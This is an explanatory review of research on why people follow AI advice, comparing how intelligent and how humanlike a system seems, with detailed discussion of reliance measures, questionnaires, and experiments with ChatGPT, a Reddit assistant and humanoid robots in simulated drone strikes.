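# What makes people follow AI advice: how intelligent the system seems, or how human it seems?

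## How reliance on AI advice is measured, and the two explanations for it

Reliance on AI advice means acting on what an AI system recommends, such as taking the dose it suggests, accepting its code, or changing an answer to match its own. People often do this, in many cases even when the system is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that a consistently unhelpful assistant still persuaded people 48% of the time when they got no feedback on whether their answers were correct. There are two common explanations. One is that people respond to AI systems much as they would to a person, because designers give the systems bodies, voices, faces and friendly characters. The other is that people defer to whatever seems to know the answer, so human features matter little, or matter only when they make a system seem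 intelligent. Getting fewer people to follow bad advice requires knowing which explanation is closer to the truth, because the remedies differ.

Suppose two users ask an AI system whether it is safe to take ibuprofen, a common painkiller, with the blood thinner warfarin. The system wrongly says yes to both, although the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. One user reads the answer in a plain text box, and the other hears the same words from a friendly talking face with a name and a warm voice. The face may make the system seem more likeable or more intelligent, but that doesn't necessarily mean the user will take the pill. To find out whether the face changes what users do, a researcher has to count what they do and have some idea of what they would have done without the advice.

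### The adviser experiment

Researchers usually measure reliance on AI advice with a method from psychological research on human advice called the judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" makes the decision and the "advisor" only recommends. The participant answers a question alone, sees the advisor's answer, and then answers again, either keeping or changing the first answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how well people use AI advice and found this sequence, sometimes with extra stages, in 20 of them.

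Participants' first answers are needed because someone who ends up agreeing with the AI may have held that view all along. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore look only at cases where the first answer differs from the AI's, so that a change of mind is visible.

Asking for a first answer also has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prefer to show the question and the advice together, because many real decisions involve no independent human answer before the AI comes in, and because people who have committed to an answer may stick to it. If so, adviser experiments probably understate how much people rely on AI in ordinary use. This matters less for the question about the face, which is answered by comparing two groups who both gave a first answer.

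For questions with a fixed set of possible answers, the standard measure is the switch rate, which Raees and Papangelis list under the name switch fraction:

switch rate = answers changed to match the advice ÷ answers that disagreed with the advice at first

Suppose a participant answers 20 questions and 10 of the answers match the AI's. After seeing the AI's advice, the participant changes 6 of the other 10 answers to match it. The switch rate is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. Counting every final answer that matches the AI's would give 16 out of 20, or 80%, but 10 of those 16 already matched before the participant saw the advice.

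Numerical estimates call for something finer, because a person can move part of the way. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance that the person moves. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, write it as:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If someone guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, hears an adviser say 200 and settles on 150, they have moved half of the way to the advice, which gives a weight of 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. Averages are usually below 0.5, so people tend to give their own estimate more weight than the adviser's.

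Those averages can hide differences in how people respond. The mean is 0.5 when ten people each move halfway toward the advice, but also when five ignore it and five adopt it fully. For this reason, Himmelstein and Budescu built a model that treats declining, adopting and compromising as separate responses. If giving an AI a face led a few people to adopt its advice fully instead of compromising, the mean might barely change, though the difference would matter a good deal to those people.

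Neither measure fits a long conversation with a chatbot very well. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists several difficulties. Users go back and forth with the system, so the advice doesn't arrive at a single moment. They may accept one argument in a reply but reject the conclusion. And much of what people ask about, such as careers or relationships, has no correct answer to score against. The paper's proposed substitutes include measuring how much of the system's text remains in the user's final text. To get a clean switch rate, an experimenter has to give up some of the features that distinguish talking to a chatbot from reading a recommendation.

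### Trust, reliance and overreliance

Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, according to a definition that *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes as among the most widely cited. Researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires that ask people to rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" from one to seven. Reliance is a behaviour, and it does not always match trust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank client who distrusts an adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best choice available, or who trusts the adviser in general but turns down one particular recommendation.

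*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a loose link between trust and reliance in a fact-checking task. The correlation between participants' trust in the AI and their tendency to follow its advice was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with it. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of invented facts and weak mathematics in AI answers, but still relied heavily on them. Everett and colleagues also describe people who say they trust a system but don't use it. Time pressure, perceived risk and confidence in one's own judgment also affect the decision, and a trust questionnaire may not measure any of them. So if users report more trust in an AI with a talking face, nobody yet knows whether more of them will follow its advice.

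Reliance in turn is neither good nor bad until one knows whether the advice was right. For a question with two possible answers, the outcomes are these:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Right answer: appropriate reliance | Wrong answer: underreliance |
| Advice is wrong | Wrong answer: overreliance | Right answer: appropriate reliance |

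Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten such questions and a system that gets seven of them right. A person who follows every recommendation also gets seven right, and one who rejects them all gets three. Someone who follows exactly seven recommendations can get anywhere from four to ten right, depending on which seven, even though the amount of reliance is the same.

Their algebra also covers people who cannot tell good advice from bad and follow some fixed share of it regardless. If *f* is the share of advice that they follow and *a* is the system's accuracy, the share of right answers to expect is:

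*f* × *a* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *a*)

If a system is right 70% of the time, raising *f* from 70% to 90% lifts the expected score from 58% to 66%. If the system is right only 40% of the time, the same rise lowers the score from 46% to 42%. A face that made people more likely to follow any recommendation, whether right or wrong, would therefore help users of a good system and hurt users of a bad one, but it would increase overreliance in both cases. Even with the better system, people would follow wrong recommendations in 27% of all decisions instead of 21%, and the gain in accuracy would hide this increase.

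For that reason Schemmer and colleagues use two rates instead of one. They measure how often people who start out wrong switch to right advice, and how often people who start out right reject wrong advice. In their experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Those who saw the AI's verdict without an explanation switched to right advice 30% of the time and rejected wrong advice 72% of the time, so they were more likely to ignore right advice than to follow wrong advice. Overreliance is not always the more common error, though it is the more alarming one when the question is about warfarin.

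Researchers use "overreliance" in different senses. Schoeffer and colleagues apply it to a series of decisions in which a person follows the system more often than the system is right. Schemmer and colleagues apply it to a single decision in which a person follows wrong advice, and this narrower sense fits the user with the pill.

### Two explanations, and the steps between a design and a decision

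The humanness explanation draws on research known as "computers as social actors". Everett and colleagues summarise its main result as showing that people apply social rules and expectations to machines and perceive personalities in them. They also report evidence that people find it natural to speak of trusting an AI, though they would not speak of trusting the moon. If users treat machines as they treat people, someone facing the friendly talking head may credit it with good intentions or feel awkward dismissing it, and so follow its advice for reasons that have little to do with how likely it is to be right.

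On the competence explanation, people follow AI advice according to how likely they think it is to be right. They judge how good the system is at the task, compare that with their own ability, and weigh what is at stake. Ibrahim and colleagues describe models of reliance with these same components. Users may badly misjudge the system's ability, since a confident tone, citations and an orderly layout can all make a false answer seem authoritative. On this explanation, users would follow a text box as readily as a face if both seemed equally expert.

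It is tempting to test the two by adding a face and seeing whether reliance goes up. Unfortunately a rise would fit both. Ibrahim and colleagues note that humanlike conversation, including follow-up questions and expressions of empathy, can influence how competent a system seems. A face might do the same. The explanations disagree about what happens in the user's mind between the design and the decision:

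design feature → what the user perceives → what the user does

The designer controls only the start of this chain. The user's perceptions are in the middle. They include anthropomorphism, which is attributing human characteristics to the system, and perceived intelligence, which is the user's judgment of how knowledgeable and capable of reasoning the system is. Researchers measure the two with separate questionnaires. The user's behaviour is at the end, and researchers measure it with the switch rate and the weight of advice.

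A humanlike design may fail to make a system seem human, and a system that seems human may still fail to gain users' reliance. A cartoon face may strike nobody as human, or users may find it charming and humanlike but still look up the drug interaction elsewhere. Everett and colleagues point out that risk and stakes affect whether people act on their attitudes. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on friendliness in chatbots, gives some idea of how this looks in data. Between 38% and 44% of participants reversed their decision, whichever version of the chatbot they met, and of the kinds of trust on the questionnaire, only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance.

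That last finding is suggestive but weaker evidence than it looks. When an experimenter randomly assigns some users a face and others a text box, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, such as age, medical knowledge and fondness for technology. If the group with the face then follows the wrong answer more often, and the difference is larger than chance would explain, the face is the cause. But users are not randomly assigned to find the system intelligent. Those who know little about drugs may be quicker both to think the system intelligent and to follow it, in which case their lack of knowledge explains both and the perception has no effect. If people answer the questionnaire at the end, they may also rate the system highly because they have already taken its advice and want to think well of that choice.

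Mediation occurs when one thing affects another through a third, as when a voice raises reliance on an AI system by making it seem intelligent. A mediation analysis estimates how much of the voice's effect on reliance happens through that perception and how much happens in other ways.

Such an analysis also has the problem with measured perceptions. Small (2011), in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability*, explains that the standard method assumes the middle variable is as good as random, once the analyst has allowed for the treatment and for what was known about each person beforehand. In most experiments the middle variable is not random, and the assumption is often implausible. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) notes that the assumption cannot be tested directly, even when the treatment is random, and recommends that analysts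 calculate how much their result would change if it were false.

A better remedy is to manipulate how intelligent and how human the system seems as well. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes two suitable designs. In a factorial design, the experimenter varies two things independently, so that each participant gets either a face or a text box, with or without signs of expertise. When the experimenter cannot set a perception directly, an encouragement design gives a random half of the participants something likely to shift it, such as a description of the system's past record. However, a cue meant to change one perception may also change the other. An impressive record might also make the system seem more like a person, so the experimenter has to measure both perceptions.

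## Perceived intelligence and perceived humanness as separate judgments

A talking face might increase reliance on a system by making it seem human or by making it seem intelligent. To find out which, experimenters need questionnaires that measure the two judgments separately. Several questionnaires exist, but some include intelligence in their measure of humanness.

### Four ways of measuring the judgments

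Godspeed is a questionnaire about robots that Bartneck, Croft and Kulic (2009), in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety*, assembled from earlier studies so that researchers could compare results. It has five scales: anthropomorphism, animacy (how alive a robot seems), likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. For each item, the respondent marks a point from 1 to 5 between two opposite words. Three of the scales have these pairs:

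| Anthropomorphism | Perceived intelligence | Likeability |
|---|---|---|
| Fake – natural | Incompetent – competent | Dislike – like |
| Machinelike – humanlike | Ignorant – knowledgeable | Unfriendly – friendly |
| Unconscious – conscious | Irresponsible – responsible | Unkind – kind |
| Artificial – lifelike | Unintelligent – intelligent | Unpleasant – pleasant |
| Moving rigidly – moving elegantly | Foolish – sensible | Awful – nice |

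Likeability has its own scale because a robot can be pleasant without seeming human or intelligent. *In Good Company?*, an experiment on the movements of a non-humanoid robot, used the likeability and intelligence scales but not the anthropomorphism one.

Bartneck and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha to check that people answer the items within a scale consistently. The statistic approaches 1 when the answers rise and fall together, and in one study it was between 0.86 and 0.93 for anthropomorphism. But consistency within each scale doesn't show that two scales measure different things. If everyone who ticked "humanlike" also ticked "competent", both scales could be perfectly consistent while measuring a single judgment. The HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024) notes that the original paper didn't test whether the answers fall into separate groups.

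Research on mind perception examines the mental capacities that people attribute to something. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) describes two dimensions that emerge from people's ratings of these capacities: agency, or intelligence, which covers reasoning and planning, and experience, which covers sensations and emotions. Participants in the study rated from 1 to 100 how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, ten for intelligence (including memory, planning and knowing) and ten for experience (including fear, happiness and guilt). The ratings fell into the two intended groups, which together accounted for 64% of the variation. Experience is not quite the same as humanness, since most people would grant a dog fear and happiness without finding it humanlike.

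Social psychologists describe people's impressions of one another in terms of warmth (whether someone means well) and competence (whether they can do what they set out to do). In the Godspeed questionnaire, "friendly" and "kind" are close to warmth, and "competent" is one of the intelligence items. *User Reliance on AI Support for Collaborative Partner Selection* (Matej Hrkalovic, Dudzik and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people choosing a partner for joint work give too much weight to good intentions and too little to competence, even when success depends mainly on competence. If people chose AI advisers in the same way, more of them could follow a warm system's advice than its ability justified.

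A model from organisational research divides trustworthiness into ability, integrity and benevolence. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to an AI assistant that comments on Reddit posts. Participants rated how much they agreed that the assistant had the expertise to analyse the post (ability), was honest (integrity) and had their best interests in mind (benevolence). Benevolence is close to warmth. Ability refers to a particular job, so it corresponds more to perceived task competence than to general intelligence.

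### Where intelligence counts as a human trait

Bartneck and colleagues mention an earlier questionnaire that divided anthropomorphism into sociability, intellect and personality. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, list rationality, civility and moral sensibility among the characteristics that people think of as uniquely human. They group emotionality and warmth separately, as traits that are typical of humans but that other species may share. On this view, anyone who judges a system to be rational attributes a human trait to it.

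Phillips and de Visser also point out that Godspeed's anthropomorphism scale mixes a robot's humanlike appearance with the human qualities that people attribute to it. The scale includes "conscious," which describes a mind, and "moving elegantly," which describes a body and so doesn't apply to a text chatbot.

A study of a translation tool shows how much the choice of items can matter. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, asked 306 people to judge a tool that had a plain text interface, with no face, voice or persona. Their anthropomorphism scale, which they adapted from an experiment on self-driving cars, had four items:

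- how smart the system seems
- how well it understands the context
- how well it could anticipate what someone is about to write
- how well it can plan and choose the best translation

None of these concerns feelings, personality or looks. Anthropomorphism in this sense predicted trust more strongly than perceived intelligence did, with coefficients of 0.67 and 0.29 after all the ratings were put on a common scale. With these items, the result supports the competence explanation at least as well as the humanness explanation, because people who think a translation tool is smart would naturally trust its translations. Someone who saw only the names of the scales would take the result as good evidence for the humanness explanation.

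In the Reddit study, Mao and colleagues used a different anthropomorphism scale, with statements that the assistant feels like a person and has its own personality and intentions. Anthropomorphism and perceived intelligence were less closely related there than for the translation tool, at 0.37 compared with 0.62 on an index where 1 would mean the two scales were indistinguishable. The systems and participants also differed, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

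### A chess engine, a toy robot and a chatbot

A chess engine plays better than any human, but in its plainest form it only prints moves. Most people would presumably rate it as competent and machinelike. They would say it can plan and decide, but not feel hope or resentment. They would rate its ability very high for chess and very low for questions about warfarin. On the scale for the translation tool, however, the engine would score as very human, because it seems smart, anticipates its opponent's replies and chooses the best option. This is a good reason to prefer items like "feels like a person". The nearest evidence is an experiment by Koda and Maes, cited by Mao and colleagues, in which people's ratings of a poker-playing agent's intelligence depended more on how well it played than on its face.

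In *Child-centered home service design for a family robot companion*, a home robot scored 4.25 out of 5 for likeability, 3.72 for perceived intelligence and only 2.83 for anthropomorphism, so people evidently liked it and thought it fairly clever without finding it especially human. *The temporal context of eye contact influences perceptions of communicative intent* provides a more direct comparison. Participants rated a human agent as more humanlike than a robot agent (2.68 against 2.25), but they rated the two similarly for intelligence (3.37 and 3.46) and liked the robot slightly more.

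Chatbots are harder to classify because they write fluently about feelings as well as facts, but participants in Colombatto and colleagues' study still rated ChatGPT much higher on intelligence than on experience, with averages of 59 and 12 out of 100. When they were asked directly whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences, 43% chose the lowest possible rating. The other 57% allowed at least some possibility, though the median rating in the whole group was only 6. Because people rate the two capacities so differently, researchers can test which rating is associated with following the system's advice.

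### Who followed ChatGPT's advice

Colombatto and colleagues recruited 500 US adults in July and August 2024, with census-based quotas for age and gender, and kept 410 after exclusions, mostly for failed attention checks. Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries, such as Colombia and Germany, had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices actually came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control the advice and made it about as accurate as the participants themselves (62.5% versus 62.7%).

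The advice conflicted with the participant's first answer on 38.6% of the questions, and participants switched to the advice in 58.3% of those cases. Switching barely changed their accuracy, which ended at 63.1%. Each question had only two possible answers, so either the participant or the advice was right whenever they disagreed. Because both were equally accurate overall, the advice must have been right in only about half of the disagreements, and participants could have done as well by tossing a coin to decide whether to switch. They were no more cautious later in the quiz, as the switch rate was 56.9% in the first half and 59.6% in the second.

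People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent switched more often, and people who credited it with more experience switched less. The statistical model behind this result has the form:

switch rate = constant + 0.31 × intelligence − 1.04 × experience + 0.01 × intelligence × experience

The switch rate is in percentage points, and the ratings run from 1 to 100. Without the last term, 0.31 would mean that, among people who gave the same experience rating, each extra point for intelligence goes with a switch rate 0.31 percentage points higher. The last term is an interaction, so the slope for each rating depends on the other rating. The slope for intelligence is 0.31 + 0.01 × experience, and the slope for experience is −1.04 + 0.01 × intelligence.

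As a result, 0.31 and −1.04 are the slopes for people whose other rating is zero, which is below the bottom of the scale. They would be the slopes for people with average ratings only if the researchers had first subtracted the average from each rating. The article doesn't say whether they did, but it seems unlikely. If −1.04 were the slope for a typical participant, raising the experience rating from 1 to 100 would lower the switch rate by 103 percentage points, which is impossible.

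If the researchers used the raw ratings, the slope for experience at the average intelligence rating is roughly −1.04 + 0.59 = −0.45, and the slope for intelligence at the average experience rating is roughly 0.31 + 0.12 = 0.43. For a typical participant, an intelligence rating ten points higher would then go with about four more switches per hundred disagreements, and an experience rating ten points higher with four or five fewer. These figures are approximate because the article reports the interaction to only two decimal places. With that rounding alone, the slope for experience could be anywhere from −0.74 to −0.15.

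The evidence is stronger for intelligence than for experience. The 95% confidence interval for the intelligence coefficient is 0.15 to 0.46, while the interval for experience is −2.04 to −0.04, which nearly includes zero. The interaction between the two was uncertain in this model but clear in a second, exploratory model that predicted each individual choice. In that model, the negative link between experience and switching was weaker among people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent.

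People who thought ChatGPT more likely to be conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25) and slightly more on the quiz (0.11). But they didn't follow it more. The correlation with switching was −0.10, and the data were about 50 times as likely with no link as with a positive one. Researchers who measured only trust might have concluded that seeming conscious makes people rely on AI.

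Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may see an emotional system as volatile or biased, which would count against it in a factual quiz. They add that a capacity for emotion might count in its favour on topics such as relationships or mental health, so the negative result may not carry over to companion apps. The study concerns the link between what users perceive and what they do. It didn't vary ChatGPT's design, so it can't show which features led some people to credit ChatGPT with feelings.

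### Trust in a Reddit assistant, and AI help with choosing a partner

The Reddit study by Mao and colleagues was an experiment with 270 US users in July 2026. Participants read a post about COVID-19 vaccines beside a panel labelled "AI Assistant". The panel showed either a summary alone or a summary with topic tags and a fact-check. Each version came with or without an explanation of why the assistant had produced its output. Mao and colleagues did not make the panel more humanlike for some participants than for others, so differences in anthropomorphism reflect how people saw much the same thing.

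People who rated the assistant as more intelligent also rated it higher for ability, integrity and benevolence, with coefficients of 0.65, 0.49 and 0.36 on a common scale. Among people who thought the assistant equally intelligent, those who saw it as more humanlike rated it higher only for benevolence (0.34), meaning that they were more inclined to think it had their interests in mind. This suggests that finding a system humanlike doesn't in itself make people think it is more knowledgeable or honest. It could still make them more likely to follow advice, since someone might trust a friendly-looking assistant about warfarin because it seems to care.

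However, the study measured trust only by questionnaire. In *Humans vs. Robots*, Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026) tracked people's eyes as a human hand, a humanoid robot hand or a three-pronged gripper pointed to something. Perceived intelligence and likeability best predicted stated trust, but trust was not directly associated with whether people used the pointing. They used it when it came from the human or humanoid hand but not from the gripper, although all three were equally reliable.

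Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues did measure behaviour. Their 397 UK participants designed an ideal partner for two games by dividing 100 points among sociability, attractiveness, trustworthiness and competence. In one game, players sent each other money and had to trust their partner to send some back. In the other, they solved puzzles together. After participants made a first profile, an AI gave them a recommended profile, a recommended profile with an explanation, or general information about which traits matter for the game. They then rated the AI and submitted a final profile. The researchers counted participants as relying on the AI if their final profile was close enough to its advice, and between 56% and 73% did not rely on it, depending on the game and the kind of help.

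People who thought the AI more intellectually capable were more likely to rely on it in both games. Those who thought it more socially capable were less likely to rely on it, though this was statistically clear only in the trust game (coefficient −0.35). At first sight, this closely matches the ChatGPT result.

People who rated the AI high on intellectual capability mostly rated it high on social capability too, and the two ratings had a correlation of about 0.75. Taken alone, social capability had a correlation with reliance of 0.03 in the trust game and 0.14 in the puzzle game. The relationship is negative only in a model that compares people who gave the same rating for intellectual capability but different ratings for social capability. That comparison is legitimate, but it does not mean that people who find an AI socially capable generally rely on it less. The correlations between intellectual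 capability and reliance were also small, at 0.10 and 0.13.

Social capability also differs from both warmth and humanness. The items covered social competence, social awareness and good social skills, and a person with bad intentions can have all three. The study therefore compares two kinds of competence and offers only indirect evidence about whether people rely more on a system that seems human.

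### Why the correlations do not show cause

Enthusiasm for AI could lead someone both to rate ChatGPT as intelligent and to follow its advice, just as knowing little about drugs could in the warfarin example. Colombatto and colleagues found that people who often used companion apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT and followed its advice less, while frequent users of assistants such as Siri followed it more. Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues asked about general attitudes to AI and used the answers to check that their three groups were alike, but their model of reliance does not adjust for those attitudes. Intelligence ratings from experiments on simulated drone strikes have the same weakness, because participants arrive with their own opinions of machines.

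People may also rate an adviser highly because they have already taken its advice, a possibility that the randomised task order in the population quiz helps to check. The quiz came first for 209 participants, while the other 201 gave their ratings first, so the quiz could not have affected their ratings. Average ratings did not differ reliably between the two groups. Intelligence was rated 60.3 by those who took the quiz first and 58.5 by those who rated first, and experience was rated 13.6 and 10.9 respectively.

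Following ChatGPT's advice could change how intelligent people rate it even if the average rating stays the same. Suppose two people would each have rated it at 60 before the quiz. If one follows its advice and then rates it at 70, while the other ignores it and rates it at 50, the average is still 60, but intelligence ratings are now linked to advice-taking. This explanation could be ruled out if the link also held among the 201 people who rated ChatGPT first. The article does not report that comparison, though the data are public. Even then, people who have just called ChatGPT intelligent might follow its advice to be consistent. The comparison also would not rule out prior liking as an explanation, because the order of the tasks does not change how much people already liked ChatGPT.

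In the partner-choice study, by contrast, participants rated the AI before they submitted their final profile, so submitting it can't have affected the ratings. But they had already seen the advice, and anyone who had privately decided to accept it may have rated the AI accordingly.

Overlapping items are a problem mainly when both measures in a correlation come from questionnaires. Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues found a correlation above 0.9 between perceived intelligence and trust, and dropped trust from their analysis because they could not separate the two. A high correlation was to be expected, because one scale included "competent" and "knowledgeable" and the other included giving good advice. In the Reddit study, perceived intelligence and ability are similarly close in meaning, so part of the link between them may come from asking nearly the same question twice. Colombatto and colleagues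 avoid this problem in their main result because they counted switches instead of asking about trust.

The Reddit experiment also shows that a correlation can be a poor guide to the effect of a design change. Participants who thought the assistant had more functions also thought it more intelligent, with a coefficient of 0.60. Showing three functions instead of one raised the first perception by 0.40. If the link were wholly causal, perceived intelligence should have risen by about 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. It rose by 0.13, which was not statistically significant after Mao and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. A cue that makes one system seem more intelligent may also have no effect on another. Adding an explanation had no detectable effect on how intelligent the Reddit assistant seemed, but in the partner-choice study, recommendations with an explanation got higher ratings for intellect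 than recommendations alone (5.61 against 5.19 out of 7).

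## Physical bodies and humanlike shape

The studies of ChatGPT and partner choice compared people who formed different impressions of roughly the same system. Robot experiments can give stronger evidence about cause, because the experimenter randomly assigns which body each person meets.

Researchers use the word "embodiment" for several things that can differ between those bodies. In *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a paper on robots that adapt to their users, it means that a robot physically exists in the user's surroundings and can act through a material body. *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents* (2026) also counts virtual bodies, so a cartoon doctor on a phone would qualify. It is clearer to keep these apart:

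- physical presence: the robot is in the room, not on a screen
- human shape: it has a head, a face, arms and so on
- social responsiveness: it reacts to what the user does, for example by objecting when the user ignores its advice

Presence and human shape can occur separately. A factory arm has only presence, while the talking face that answers the question about warfarin has only a human shape, at least from the neck up. Responsiveness depends partly on the body, since a robot with eyes can look at whoever is speaking, but shape alone is not enough to make a robot responsive. *Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026) cites experiments in which a robot's gaze affected the part people took in a conversation, and others in which vocal and nonverbal cues affected how persuasive a robot was.

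### A robot in the room and its projection

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) varied these features in two experiments on simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial images of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four images carried a tick for enemies, and four carried a tilde (~) for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which symbol it had carried and how confident they were. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile.

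The researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. They never told participants whether an answer was right. The robot described itself as fallible and said that the final decision was the participant's. It could not actually process images, and its program made it disagree with the participant in half of the rounds, regardless of who was right.

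The first experiment had 135 participants from a university. Sixty-six sat two metres from a 1.75-metre-tall humanoid robot with a moving face, arms and torso. The other 69 saw an animated version of the robot, projected at the same height, with the same speech and gestures.

When the robot disagreed, participants switched to its answer 58.3% of the time. When it agreed, they changed their answer only 1.2% of the time, so they weren't changing their minds at random. In 61.9% of disagreements, they also went against their first judgment when deciding about the missile. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but after a disagreement only 53.8% of their final answers were right.

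Those percentages also allow a rough estimate of overreliance. If people were as accurate before disagreements as they were overall, they must have abandoned about 53% of their right answers and about 72% of their wrong ones, so they had some sense of when they were wrong.

The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference to any of this. Participants were no more inclined to follow the robot in the room than the projection, either in identifying targets or in deciding whether to fire. The experiment could have missed a small effect, though, because each person had only six disagreements with the robot. The margin of error on a difference between the two groups is about seven percentage points either way if every answer is treated as independent, and probably wider if not.

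### A humanoid, a talking machine and a quiet machine

Both versions of the robot looked and behaved a lot like a person, and Holbrook and colleagues thought this might have hidden any effect of presence. For the second experiment, they recruited 423 US adults online and randomly assigned each to one of three on-screen robots. The humanoid was the animated robot from the first experiment. The talking machine was an inert device with cameras, but it used the humanoid's voice and made the same remarks, such as "Thank you for changing your mind". The quiet machine looked the same as the talking one and explained the task aloud, but then gave its identifications in a text box and didn't react to participants' choices.

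| Robot | Switch rate after disagreement | Anthropomorphism rating (1–5) | Intelligence rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 67.9% | 2.61 | 4.00 |
| Talking machine | 68.9% | 2.54 | 4.17 |
| Quiet machine | 65.1% | 2.30 | 3.97 |

The humanoid and the talking machine used the same words and voice, so comparing them shows the effect of a human shape. The shape added nothing, as the switch rate was a point lower with the humanoid. The two machines looked the same but differed in speech and responsiveness, and the switch rate was 3.8 points higher with the talking one. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that humanlike social interaction can modestly increase trust, largely regardless of physical shape.

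Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the 3.8-point gap and the 2.8-point gap between the humanoid and the quiet machine are both within the margin of error. With about 140 people per group and six disagreements each, that margin is about 4.5 points either way, again treating every answer as independent.

The researchers rely instead on a regression that compares how much the robot's disagreement changed people's answers in each group. They report that this effect was reliably different for both talking robots. But the coding printed with the regression is hard to reconcile with the results. Taken literally, it implies that people who had correctly identified civilians changed their answer about 14% of the time after the quiet machine agreed with them and about 99% of the time after it disagreed. Across all robots and targets, the actual rates were 2.2% and 67.3%.

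The numbers fit much better if the coding was reversed, so that the model predicts repeated answers and uses disagreement as its baseline. In that case, the differences between the robots after a disagreement have p-values of 0.33 and 0.24 and could easily be due to chance. The statistically significant results would then come mostly from the few people who changed their answer after the robot had *agreed* with them, which has little to do with following advice. This is an inference from the printed figures, and a reanalysis of the public data could settle it. Until then, the raw percentages are safer to rely on.

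The accuracy figures in the second experiment are also puzzling. Participants' accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3% after a disagreement. If they had switched answers two-thirds of the time regardless of who was right, it would have fallen to about 45%. The lower figure suggests that they gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, but the article reports the opposite.

The experiment is a better test of human shape than of perceived humanness. Participants rated the humanoid only 0.31 points more humanlike than the quiet machine on a five-point scale, and barely more humanlike than the talking machine. A robot that seemed much more like a person might have had more influence. The experiment also didn't include a plain text box for comparison, because even the quiet machine began by talking to people about the task.

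### Ratings of intelligence and task competence

Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent switched more often in both experiments. When the robot disagreed, participants who rated its intelligence one standard deviation higher (about 0.7 points on the five-point scale) had 1.7 times the odds of switching in the first experiment and 1.9 times the odds in the second. If the chance of switching were otherwise 50%, it would be 63% in the first experiment and 65% in the second.

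This difference is bigger than any between the robots. But participants rated the robot after the last round, so following its advice may have raised their ratings.

In the second experiment, participants also rated how good they and the robot were at this particular task, from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect). They gave the robot an average of 3.78 and themselves 2.85, but they were right 65% of the time before hearing from the robot, and the robot did no better than chance. Those who saw a wider gap in the robot's favour switched their answers more often. This fits the competence explanation closely, but participants also gave these ratings after the task.

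Participants' confidence is more informative on this point, because they first rated it before the robot said anything. In the first experiment, their average initial confidence was 66% in the answers they kept after the robot disagreed, and 49% in the answers they gave up. The second experiment had nearly the same result. So people gave way mostly when they were unsure, as one would expect if they were looking for the right answer. This isn't conclusive, because someone who finds it awkward to contradict a robot would presumably also give in more easily when unsure.

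The first experiment leaves open whether a robot's physical presence increases reliance by making the robot seem more intelligent. People who sat with the physical robot rated it slightly more intelligent than people who saw the projection did (4.09 against 3.86), but they didn't follow it detectably more. This doesn't rule out the competence explanation, because the gap in ratings was only about a third of a standard deviation. Even if the whole correlation between perceived intelligence and switching were causal, a gap of that size would raise the switch rate by only about five percentage points, which the experiment was too small to detect reliably.

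### Earlier findings on physical presence

Older experiments had given reason to expect a larger effect. In one by Bainbridge and colleagues (2011), which Holbrook and colleagues cite, a humanoid robot asked people to do odd things, such as throw books in the trash. People were more likely to comply when the robot was in the room than when they saw it on a screen. Presence mattered less for more ordinary requests, and participants readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it over live video too.

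Studies disagree about whether people respond differently to a physical robot because it is real or because it is in the room with them. Kidd and Breazeal, in *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions*, found that people responded differently to a robot and an animated character, and concluded that they would respond to a real robot in much the same way if it were somewhere else. *The benefit of being physically present* (Li, 2015), a survey of 33 experiments, suggests instead that presence matters. Robots were more persuasive, and people saw them more positively, when they were in the room than when they were on a screen, but people responded no differently to a robot on a screen and a virtual character. The survey looked at the direction of the effects, so it is better evidence that presence tends to help than of how much it helps.

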